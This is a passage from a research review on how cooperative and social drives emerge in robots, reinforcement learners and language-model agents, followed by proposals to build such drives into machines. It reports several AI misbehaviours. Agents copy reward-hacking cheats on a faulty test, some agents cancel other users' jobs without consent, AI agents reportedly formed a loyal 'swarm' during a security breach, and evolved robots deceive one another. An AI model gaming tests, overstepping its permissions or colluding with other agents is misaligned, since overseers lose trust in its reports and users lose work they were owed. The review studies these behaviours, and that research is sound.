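The robots never hid the food completely. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by lighting up. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half of the time. This behaviour persisted because selection had become too weak to remove it, though an observer might call it generous.

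These two experiments used different tasks, so the contrast between them doesn't prove that kinship made the difference. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, had already made a fairer comparison in the food-and-poison arena. They grouped robots either with clones or with unrelated robots, and selected either the best individuals or the best colonies. In three of the four combinations, robots evolved useful signals, which marked food in some populations and warned of poison in others, and collected more food than robots with disabled lights.

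Only unrelated robots under individual selection evolved to deceive each other. They lit up far from the food, which probably lured competitors away, and their colonies did worse than colonies without lights. So nearly identical robots evolved either to help or to deceive, depending on which robots shared genes and whose score counted in selection. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* similarly reports that, in pairs of robots without memory, clones often helped each other, while unrelated robots helped less than they would have by chance.

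Copies of an AI model are as alike as clones. If they competed and multiplied as these robots did, selection could favour helping other copies without favouring any concern for people.

Robots with identical genes don't always evolve to communicate. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) evolved pairs of genetically identical simulated robots and scored each pair by how long the two robots spent over a patch of food. In one run, a robot signalled when it was on the food. In another, the robots signalled almost constantly, which helped them find each other, and in a third they never signalled. All three pairs did about equally well. In a single further run, the robots had a compass pointing to the food, and signalling disappeared by generation 90. Though it is only one run, this suggests that the signals evolved because they helped robots find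 food, rather than because of anything like a wish for company.

### Guilt and envy among apple pickers

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning instead of selection. They put groups of five learners into two simple video games in which each apple earns 1 point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the field to clean a polluted river, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more are left nearby, and never grow back in an area picked bare. In both games, a player can give up 1 point to fine another player 50.

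Ordinary learners, which sought only their own points, failed to cooperate in either game. The researchers then added a dislike of inequality, based on an economic model of human behaviour:

adjusted reward = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

The researchers describe the α term as a crude model of envy and the β term as a crude model of guilt. Both terms compare the agents' running totals of reward, in which older rewards count for less. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, if an agent's total is 6 and each of the others has 10, the envy term subtracts 5 × 4 = 20. If the totals are reversed, the guilt term subtracts only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2.

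Guilt was enough to solve Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned the river, and the group collected many apples. But this worked only if most of the group felt guilt, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, while a single envious agent was enough to make the group pick sustainably. That agent fined the greedy pickers until they learned to hold back, but the fines took a huge number of points from the group. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, where punishing someone for being ahead doesn't directly teach them to clean.

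Both motives worked partly because they acted immediately. Picking too many apples brings a reward now but does harm later, and learners have trouble linking the harm to the picking. When the researchers delayed the extra penalty, its benefit disappeared. This fits Byrnes's view that social drives make up for imperfect planning.

Hughes and colleagues designed these motives by hand. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) evolved them instead. A population of 50 agents played the same two games in groups of five. Each agent learned as before, but it also had a tiny "reward network" that turned all the players' rewards into an extra reward for the agent. Selection acted on these networks. Without them, groups scored about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, the scores they get by picking every apple as fast as they can.

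When each agent had its own network and met others at random, the networks tended to become selfish. Scores didn't improve in Cleanup and improved only moderately in Harvest. Cooperation evolved in two other arrangements:

- The researchers matched cooperative agents with each other. Groups then scored very well, but only if the agents also had reward networks.
- All five players used the same reward network, and networks spread according to the whole group's score. Groups then did as well as those with the handwritten dislike of inequality, even though agents still met at random.

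The matching result gives some support to Hall's moral ladder, in which nice machines get ahead by finding each other. But in this experiment the researchers matched the agents, using a measure of cooperativeness they calculated themselves. A social motive evolved only after they had arranged for its benefits to go to other agents with the same motive, much as kinship and competition between groups can do in nature.

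### Adding concern for others directly

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave 64 learners six "genes" each and had them play the prisoner's dilemma. A learner's reward included its opponent's payoff, multiplied by the fraction of genes they shared. Learners cooperated when this fraction exceeded c/b, where c is what a cooperator gives up and b is what its opponent gains. With b = 3 and c = 1, they would have to share at least three of their six genes. Without the added reward, they all defected. This result is less surprising than the one from the robots, because the learners were rewarded directly for their relatives' success, which Waibel and colleagues never did with their robots.

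*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) separated understanding another agent's need from caring about it. One agent, the Possessor, could eat its food or pass it to a Partner that had no other way to get any. The Possessor's reward depended on keeping its own energy close to a comfortable level, so eating was always the best choice for itself. Even when it could see the Partner's energy, it rarely shared. It learned to share only when the researchers made the Partner's distress count half as much as its own.

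In a harder version, the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from outward expressions and carry food to it. The two survived together for about 350 steps when the Possessor only perceived the Partner's need, and about 2,150 when the need affected the Possessor's reward but it couldn't perceive the need directly. With both, they survived for 2,600 to 2,800 steps. This supports Sotala's view that caring requires something beyond understanding. In this experiment, training the Possessor to look after itself didn't produce it.

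The agents in the apple games could read each other's rewards directly, which people can't do. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed this advantage in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Each agent learned to predict its own rewards, then estimated how well others were doing by imagining itself in their place. In their version of Cleanup, called Clean Up, agents that combined these estimates with a dislike of inequality collected more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much.

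However, the groups with the highest total scores often left one agent with almost nothing. In another game, Escape Room, some agents have to give up reward to pull a lever so that others can leave. When agents kept a record of everyone's estimated rewards across games, they took turns at the lever instead of leaving it to the same agents.

In the main experiments, all the agents had the same tastes, so an agent could judge quite reliably what another would like by imagining itself in the other's place. An AI that judged people this way might wrongly assume they would enjoy whatever it finds rewarding.

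### Cooperation without an added motive

Self-interested learners can also cooperate if they have a reason to care about the future. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows when this happens in the donation game. Its discount factor, γ, is the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. Defection is again the best choice in a single round, but cooperation can be stable when the game is repeated.

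One strategy that worked reliably in their simulations was to repeat a move after a good result and switch after a bad one. Suppose both players use it and one defects once. The defector gets b immediately, but both players defect in the next round and get 0, after which they return to cooperating. If the defector had cooperated instead, it would have earned b − c in both rounds. Cooperation is therefore better when

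(b − c) + γ(b − c) > b

This simplifies to γ > c/(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, a reward in the next round has to be worth more than half as much as a reward now. If strangers rely on reputation instead, a simple strategy of helping those in good standing is stable when γq > c/b, where q is again the probability of knowing someone's reputation. Agents can also learn the rules for judging reputations. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that developed such rules and cooperation together, with no reward except the game's.

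Geng and colleagues also found that learners that begin with high expectations of cooperation may mistakenly keep cooperating in one-round games, because they try defection too rarely to learn that it earns more. With b = 3 and c = 1, this can happen if they choose at random less than about 42 per cent of the time. If they experiment more, the cooperation disappears.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, produced lasting cooperation among agents that sought only their own reward. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learner and half against opponents with simple, randomly chosen strategies. Since the agents didn't know whom they were facing, they learned to work out an opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it.

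An opponent can extort an agent that adapts by playing so that the agent's best response is to cooperate more, while the opponent takes the larger share. In experiments, two agents that had learned to extort pushed each other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. Agents that trained only against another learner, or that knew whom they were facing, ended up defecting.

### Cooperative behaviour and cooperative motives

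Weis and colleagues' agents cooperated, but nothing in their reward gave them a reason to value the other player's welfare. We couldn't distinguish them from agents that did value it by looking only at their final moves. The standard definitions in this research don't help us tell the two apart, because they concern an act's effects. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* defines an act as altruistic if it helps another individual and reduces the helper's own fitness. By this definition, a robot with 33 connections can be altruistic without wanting anything for its groupmates.

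Researchers who add a motive know what they rewarded, but a name like "guilt" can mislead. The guilt in the apple games isn't sympathy, because an agent could avoid it by eating less, and it disappears if everyone is equally poor. Hughes and colleagues also put pairs of agents in separate rooms, where they could affect each other only by pressing a button. Guilty agents gave away apples even when this could only reduce their own supply, envious agents removed a richer player's apples without gaining any themselves, and ordinary learners did neither.

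A learner may also come to seek something other than what the researchers rewarded, like the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests. The Possessor might have learned to respond to the Partner's hunger or just to deliver food regularly. Yoshida and Man found that a Possessor that could see the Partner's energy level was more likely to feed the Partner when that level was low, which is some evidence that it responded to hunger. But this concern is very limited, with one recipient and one way to help.

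The worlds in these experiments are tiny. Cleanup is played on a grid of 25 by 18 squares, and each game lasts 1,000 steps. Most of the agents also have equal power, since they have the same abilities and can punish each other or stop helping. The Partner is an exception because it could do nothing in return for food. That experiment shows that an added motive can protect a helpless agent, at least when the stronger agent can't remove that motive.

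To test motives better, researchers could train agents as equals and then take away one agent's ability to refuse or retaliate. Agents that had cooperated only because of mutual extortion would have no reason to continue once they noticed the change. Agents that valued the weaker one's welfare would still have a reason to leave it some apples.

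## Do language-model agents cooperate, and with whom?

Unlike the food-sharing robots and the apple pickers, which started out knowing nothing about people, language models learn from more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) describe how developers use this writing to make a chatbot. In pre-training, the model learns to predict human text. People then judge its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind of answer they approve of.

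Both stages of training can teach social behaviour. Human writing is full of thanks, apologies, promises and grudges, and a model can't predict it well without learning when people express them. The later stage rewards politeness and helpfulness. So a language model can apologise much as a guilty person would, although it didn't go through the evolution that gave people guilt.

This weakens any argument that rests on artificial minds' lack of an evolutionary history, including Zador and LeCun's case against machine ambition. Bostrom may be right that an artificial mind *need not* share any human motive, but one that learned from human text is hardly a random draw from all possible minds. Learning from human text is also a plausible mechanism for what Heylighen and Sekatskaya expect, which is that models will absorb human morality. But it explains only how models produce moral behaviour, and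 a model that can play a moral role can also play an immoral one.

Phelps and Russell had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, play economic games in the role of an altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish character. The model's choices fitted the role to some extent, especially in the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has no say. If one sentence of instructions can make a model generous or selfish, its generosity may come from the role rather than from a lasting drive.

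Language models often differ from people in how much they cooperate. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 comparisons of models with people and finds the models mostly fairer or more cooperative. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time and people 37 per cent. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), five small open models played repeated games, and none matched the human cooperation rate. Training for agreeableness could explain some of the extra cooperation, though these comparisons don't isolate its effect.

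### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether this makes them less cooperative, mainly with a four-player public goods game. Each player keeps its points or puts them in a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. Each point contributed returns only half a point to the contributor, so a player always earns more by keeping its points, but if all four contribute, they all double their points.

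GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When the researchers made it work through 15 steps first, it contributed in only 33 per cent of trials. They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 single-round trials, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
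|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation fell in every row, but the differences between rows are at least as large as the drops. Claude with reasoning cooperated far more than DeepSeek's model without reasoning.

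In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 players earned 740. But in mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by leaving the contributions to them. This could lead to the kind of selection that worries Hendrycks, because a customer who compared the two models' scores within a mixed group would choose o1. If every customer did so, they would all end up with less.

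Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, added rewards and punishments. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each copy had 20 tokens per round, and the pot was multiplied by 1.6. Players began each round by choosing between two groups. In one group, members could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. The researchers told the models the rules but suggested no goal.

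Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary, non-reasoning model, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment this one was based on. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, so more reasoning doesn't always mean less cooperation. The ordinary models also kept up cooperation without much of the angry punishment that helps hold human groups together. People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while each ordinary model punished at most half as often as it rewarded.

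The evidence on newer models is more mixed. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. In single rounds, the recent models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. However, the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so the models that defected may just have been following instructions.

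*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models from seven companies. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated even after a betrayal. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Cooperation varied with the company that made the model. Anthropic's models stayed between 69 and 72 per cent, while Google's ranged from 8 to 57. Since all the companies first train their models on human writing, much of the difference probably comes from later training, which fits Boudry and Friederich's view that it matters who breeds the AI systems.

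Reasoning may make models more strategic rather than more selfish. According to *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded more strongly to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. In a game where cooperating was also best for the individual, the reasoning models cooperated every time. This resembles Byrnes's strategic mind, which acts as if it had a social drive whenever that is useful.

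Language-model agents cooperate if the incentives are right. Tewolde and colleagues measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The models achieved 7 per cent in single rounds, 59 per cent when the same players met repeatedly, 70 per cent when they could hand their decision to a mediator, and 80 per cent when they could sign contracts that included payments. Reputation helped much less, yielding 23 to 32 per cent. The researchers then simulated a society in which users switch to whichever model scores best. Cooperation rose above 90 per cent with repetition, mediators or contracts, but without them this switching drove out the more cooperative models.

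The models mostly justified cooperating by what they would gain from it. That is encouraging for trade between AI agents of similar standing, but less so for people an AI does not need or fear.

A longer memory doesn't reliably increase cooperation either, although reciprocity depends on remembering what a partner did. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when given a history of one round and 25 per cent when given 80 rounds. Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated, regardless of the length of the history.

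### Which dispositions survive among model agents?

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes let selection act on agents' strategies. Each agent started with 10 units. In each round, a donor gave some of its units to a random partner, who received twice that amount. The half with the most units at the end survived. New agents then wrote strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. The process ran for ten generations.

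Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge, that the experiment had no comparison in which survivors were picked at random. Each new agent rewrites the advice it receives, so if a model tends to make that advice friendlier, cooperation would rise even with random survivors. The agents were also told to maximise their units and that only the best half would survive, so they evolved a plan for winning.

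*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate the evolution of morality among hunter-gatherers. Agents gathered plants, hunted, shared food, talked, robbed, fought and had children. Each run began with eight agents, two from each of four moral types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, and kin-focused agents also cared about relatives. Reciprocal agents cared about those who cared about others in return, and universal agents cared about everyone. The researchers counted which types still had living members after 80 steps.

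| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Over 20 runs, universal agents survived 12 times, reciprocal agents 10, kin-focused agents 8 and selfish agents 4. When food was plentiful, families accepted the universal agents' help and used what they saved to raise children. When it was scarce, reciprocal agents did well by sharing with each other and shutting out free-riders, while selfish agents sometimes attacked one another. Universal agents did best when agents couldn't see each other's types. In those runs, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for cheats, but universal agents helped regardless. Hall expects visible motives to help nice machines, but in this simulation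 the universal agents, the nicest type, benefited least from them.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. With so few runs I would put it more cautiously, especially as selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones when food was plentiful. The simulation also can't show that a moral disposition would arise by itself, because the researchers wrote each agent's disposition into its instructions and children inherited it unchanged. The model playing the agents had also learned from human stories, in which selfish characters often come to a bad end, and this may have influenced how the agents treated each other.

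### How does conduct spread between agents?

People copy those around them because they want to belong, and language models also copy. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by using a trick the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or accept failure. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated.

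Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the other OpenAI models in the study and two open models showed the same pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

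Vaid compares this copying with human conformity and suggests that models pick it up from human text and from training that rewards approval. Vaid also considers a simpler explanation, that the record shows agents a method that works. Both seem to play a part. Cheating fell from 96 to 68 per cent when an added line reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so approval mattered. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents that saw one still copied it. Who had cheated made a smaller difference. All 84 agents copied a cheat that the record attributed to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt.

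Good conduct also spread, but less easily. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 when there were two such warnings. But once the record included an accepted cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid planted a single persistent cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30 per cent of agents were cheating, but only 12 per cent were when honest agents had posted warnings.

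Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had first seen an empty record. The difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. A person who learns to cut corners at work may carry the habit to the next job, but these models' weights never changed, and the influence came mainly from the text in front of them.

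The same sensitivity can produce something that looks like parochial altruism. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) sorted eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and had them share out points for ten rounds. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to a member of its own group minus the points it gave to an outsider, out of ten.

When giving points away took nothing from the agents, the group's name alone often produced 6 to 9 points of favouritism. When agents could keep the points instead, the name's effect fell to about 2 points, and most of the favouritism came from what the agents had seen. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, a history of playing together added roughly 3.5 to 8 points, and agents extended the favouritism to strangers with the same label. Chen also wrote false histories. When these showed the agent's group treating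 everyone equally, favouritism almost disappeared, and when they showed the group favouring outsiders, the agent favoured outsiders too.

So group loyalty in these models depends largely on the examples they see, and people could presumably change it by changing those examples. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 went further and split the points evenly after real play. But Astra still responded strongly to an invented history in which each group favoured itself.

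Agents have also formed groups that nobody assigned them to. In 2026, AI agents caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) cites an investigation which found that the agents collaborated spontaneously, called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective", and strongly pressured each other to conform, to the point of "dying" for the group. Among humans we would call this loyalty. It made the agents better at working with each other but benefited nobody outside the swarm.

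### Can a cooperative team serve people badly?

This can happen without agents breaking any rules. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine that all used the same model. The team had a project manager and eight programmers who couldn't message each other. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average bill per patient at or below 1,000 dollars.

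No program could do both. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and treatment cost $4,000 per patient. Catching 95 per cent of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost $108,000, or an average of $1,080 across all 100 patients, not counting the other patients' care. The agents therefore had to decide how much weight to give patients' lives.

The gap between teams and single agents in detecting sepsis was largest for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study. Its team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than its single agent's, so it missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two models. But more capable models don't always do worse in teams. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation,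 Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, the effect seen when bystanders each leave it to someone else to call for help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did notice. These three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task.

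Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. An agent that keeps to its assigned part is following instructions, which developers usually want. The agents were good colleagues and weren't hostile to the patients, but none of them had been assigned to protect the patients.

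A different problem appears when each agent serves its own user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, and the coordinator achieved 64 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent.

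Many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. But the runs with such interference usually produced better results for the group, so a developer who selected for the group's score might also select for interference.

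In another setting, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. With each of the four models tested, at least one agent made a change that went against the request in most team runs. The main problem may have been timing, since the agent that placed the order had usually been sent the request but often hadn't read it yet. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73 per cent of reruns, compared with 46 per cent without the rule.

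Clear instructions also worked well in a simulated clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments for their patients. The instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. That suggests the agents often lacked a procedure rather than goodwill. Sotala's worry about an AI that attaches itself to one person's wishes still applies, since a personal assistant has that job and can be devoted to its user without being concerned for everyone.

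### Do models favour other models over people?

In studies of cooperation so far, language models' partners have mostly been other AIs. Researchers have also looked for signs that models prefer AIs to humans. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models chose between two texts about a product or scientific paper, one written by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They mostly preferred the machine-written text. If companies let models make hiring or buying decisions, people who write without AI could lose out even though the models aren't hostile to them.

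The preference looks more like a taste for model-written text than loyalty to copies of oneself. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses the results and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. We would expect one if the models had been selected to help their copies, as the cloned robots were.

Soffer and colleagues tested whom language models trust. Twelve open models answered questions after seeing seven participants agree on the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3 per cent of the time when they had no information about the participants, 17.4 per cent when the participants were labelled as AI assistants, and 11.8 per cent when they were labelled as humans, which isn't reliably different from 13.3. When the participants came from a rival group with a meaningless colour name, the rate was 4.2 per cent. So the models trusted other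 AIs slightly more, but they didn't discount humans as they did the rival group. Soffer and colleagues suggest this may be because the models were trained to defer to people, or because they assumed unlabelled participants were human. Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, found a similar exception in how models share. They divided 64 agents into two groups and had them allocate points between pairs of recipients, where more for one meant less for the other. Agents favoured their own group over another group of agents, but not when the instructions said the other group consisted of people.

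Wang and colleagues think that models absorb the favouritism from human social data, and that a separate learned norm suppresses it when the model recognises a human. If they are right, training can teach models to restrain a human bias they picked up by imitation, which is encouraging. But the norm protects people only when the model recognises them as human, and an agent that deals with thousands of accounts may often have to guess which ones belong to humans.

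The "humans" in these experiments were only labels in the instructions. Fewer studies pair models with real people, and *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) notes that communication, the most powerful way to sustain cooperation between humans, remains almost untested in games between people and AI. A model's written reasoning can also leave its choices unexplained. In one case in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), a model treated one partner differently from others, and the reason wasn't clear from what it wrote.

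The recipient in a dictator game can neither refuse nor retaliate, so the game comes closest to a situation in which nobody can resist a machine. In Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o still gave away half of its money, and the four reasoning models gave between 28 and 42 per cent on average. But the money was imaginary, and *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* reports that some models wrote that they seemed to be taking part in a test. Their sharing therefore doesn't rule out Machiavellian tit-for-tat, because a player using that strategy would also share in a test.

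## Which social drives have people proposed to build into machines?

Language models picked up most of their social habits from human text and from training meant to make them useful. Some researchers would rather choose a social drive and build it in. They have to decide what the drive is, whom it concerns, how to install it and how to keep the machine from losing it.

### Rewarding machines for human happiness

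The computer scientist Bill Hibbard published one of the earliest plans in 2001. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) argues that people have to live with the competitive motives evolution gave them but can choose the motives of machines. Hibbard describes a mind as a set of learning processes driven by rewards. In humans, the rewards include social feelings like gratitude and sympathy, which reward cooperation. He thinks a machine could manage with one social reward, the happiness of all humans. He would leave out anger and jealousy, which he considers very dangerous in a machine.

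Hibbard's machine would learn to recognise how satisfied people were from the way they expressed it. It would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction with life than to passing pleasure, so that it wouldn't indulge people in ways that made them miserable later. It would also try to help the least happy first, as parents often concentrate on the child who needs them most. Suppose one policy gives three people happiness scores of 9, 9 and 1, and another gives each of them 6. The first has the higher total, 19 against 18, but the machine would choose the second, because Hibbard wanted to stop a majority from benefiting by oppressing a minority.

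Under this rule, the machine could raise the lowest score by letting an incurably unhappy person die. Hibbard's solution is to keep counting people after they die, at the lowest possible score. But then the first death would fix the lowest score permanently, and the machine would have no reason to help anyone still alive unless it also considered the next-lowest score. Hibbard saw that an inconsolable person would cause a similar problem, and he hoped that a superintelligence could console everyone.

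He relied on politics to make sure that machines had this drive rather than another. He wanted a public movement to demand regulation of machines' motives, international treaties to spread that regulation, and public research money to help regulated projects outcompete illegal ones.

Critics objected that a machine rewarded for expressions of happiness would manufacture huge numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would be better than we are at telling people from dolls. He never accepted that objection, but he retracted the plan in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) because the machine could increase its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the same danger in a machine that maximises the satisfaction of preferences, which could alter people's brains to give them desires that are easy to fulfil.

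Better perception doesn't solve this problem, because the machine could recognise satisfaction perfectly and still prefer to produce it by the easiest method. Sotala's pleasure in his friend's doll collection is different, because he wants her to have the dolls she likes and doesn't want to make her like cheaper ones. Hibbard replaced his plan with a two-stage design in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), and later proposed that a machine should judge outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. If the machine uses the values people had before it affected them, it gains nothing by changing their values. But people also change their values for good reasons, and a machine that always used their old values would hold them back.

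### Emotions a machine can't switch off

Mark Waser argued that intelligent systems must become ethical, but he wanted designers to build in safe motives rather than wait for this to happen. *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (2010) proposes a hierarchy of motives. The top level is a fixed goal that is meant to be best for everyone, including the machines. The bottom level consists of reflex-like "sensations, emotions, and attentional effects" that push the machine towards acceptable behaviour even if it is immature, mistaken, faulty or sabotaged. For example, if a machine wrongly calculated that cheating would serve the top goal, something like guilt could still hold it back.

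In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser (2014) puts more weight on the emotions. He thinks people behave well mainly because of their moral sense and often use reasoning to excuse selfish acts. So he wants machines to have moral emotions that can override calculation and that they can't modify. People can't simply turn off guilt and shame, and he thinks such feelings save most of us from addiction and greed.

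His example of what can go wrong is Eurisko, a program that invented its own rules of thumb and scored them by their usefulness. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, reported in 1983 that one rule had reached almost the highest possible score, 999. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Another rule rated all the rules the program had invented as terrible and marked them for deletion. Luckily, it was among the first to be deleted as a result. Because the rules could edit Eurisko's code, they could also have edited any safeguard. Lenat finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it.

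Yudkowsky has argued that sealing off a machine's goals in this way won't work in the long run. He may be right, because a machine that can't edit its own guilt might still build a successor that has none. It might also learn to avoid whatever triggers the guilt, as people do when they cross the street to avoid a beggar. So besides being unable to change the emotion directly, the machine has to want what the emotion is meant to achieve.

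Waser's list also includes an unusual drive, a desire to have equals. This directly addresses the power imbalance, since a machine that wanted peers would try to preserve others who could restrain it. But those peers might all be machines. Waser also insists that morality shouldn't distinguish between minds made of different materials, and he criticises Yudkowsky for putting human needs first. In a conflict between people and machines, Hibbard's machine would serve the people, whereas Waser's might side with the machines if they had the better case.

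Morgan Waser's *Evaluating Human Drives and Needs for a Safe Motivational System* (2014) concentrates on a drive for community, which it links to empathy, love, loneliness, gratitude, trust and pity. A machine with this drive would follow the rules because it wouldn't want the community to look down on it. Its behavior would then depend largely on which community it wanted to belong to. Vaid's agents copied cheats that their teammates had got away with, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face pressed each other to conform for the good of the swarm.

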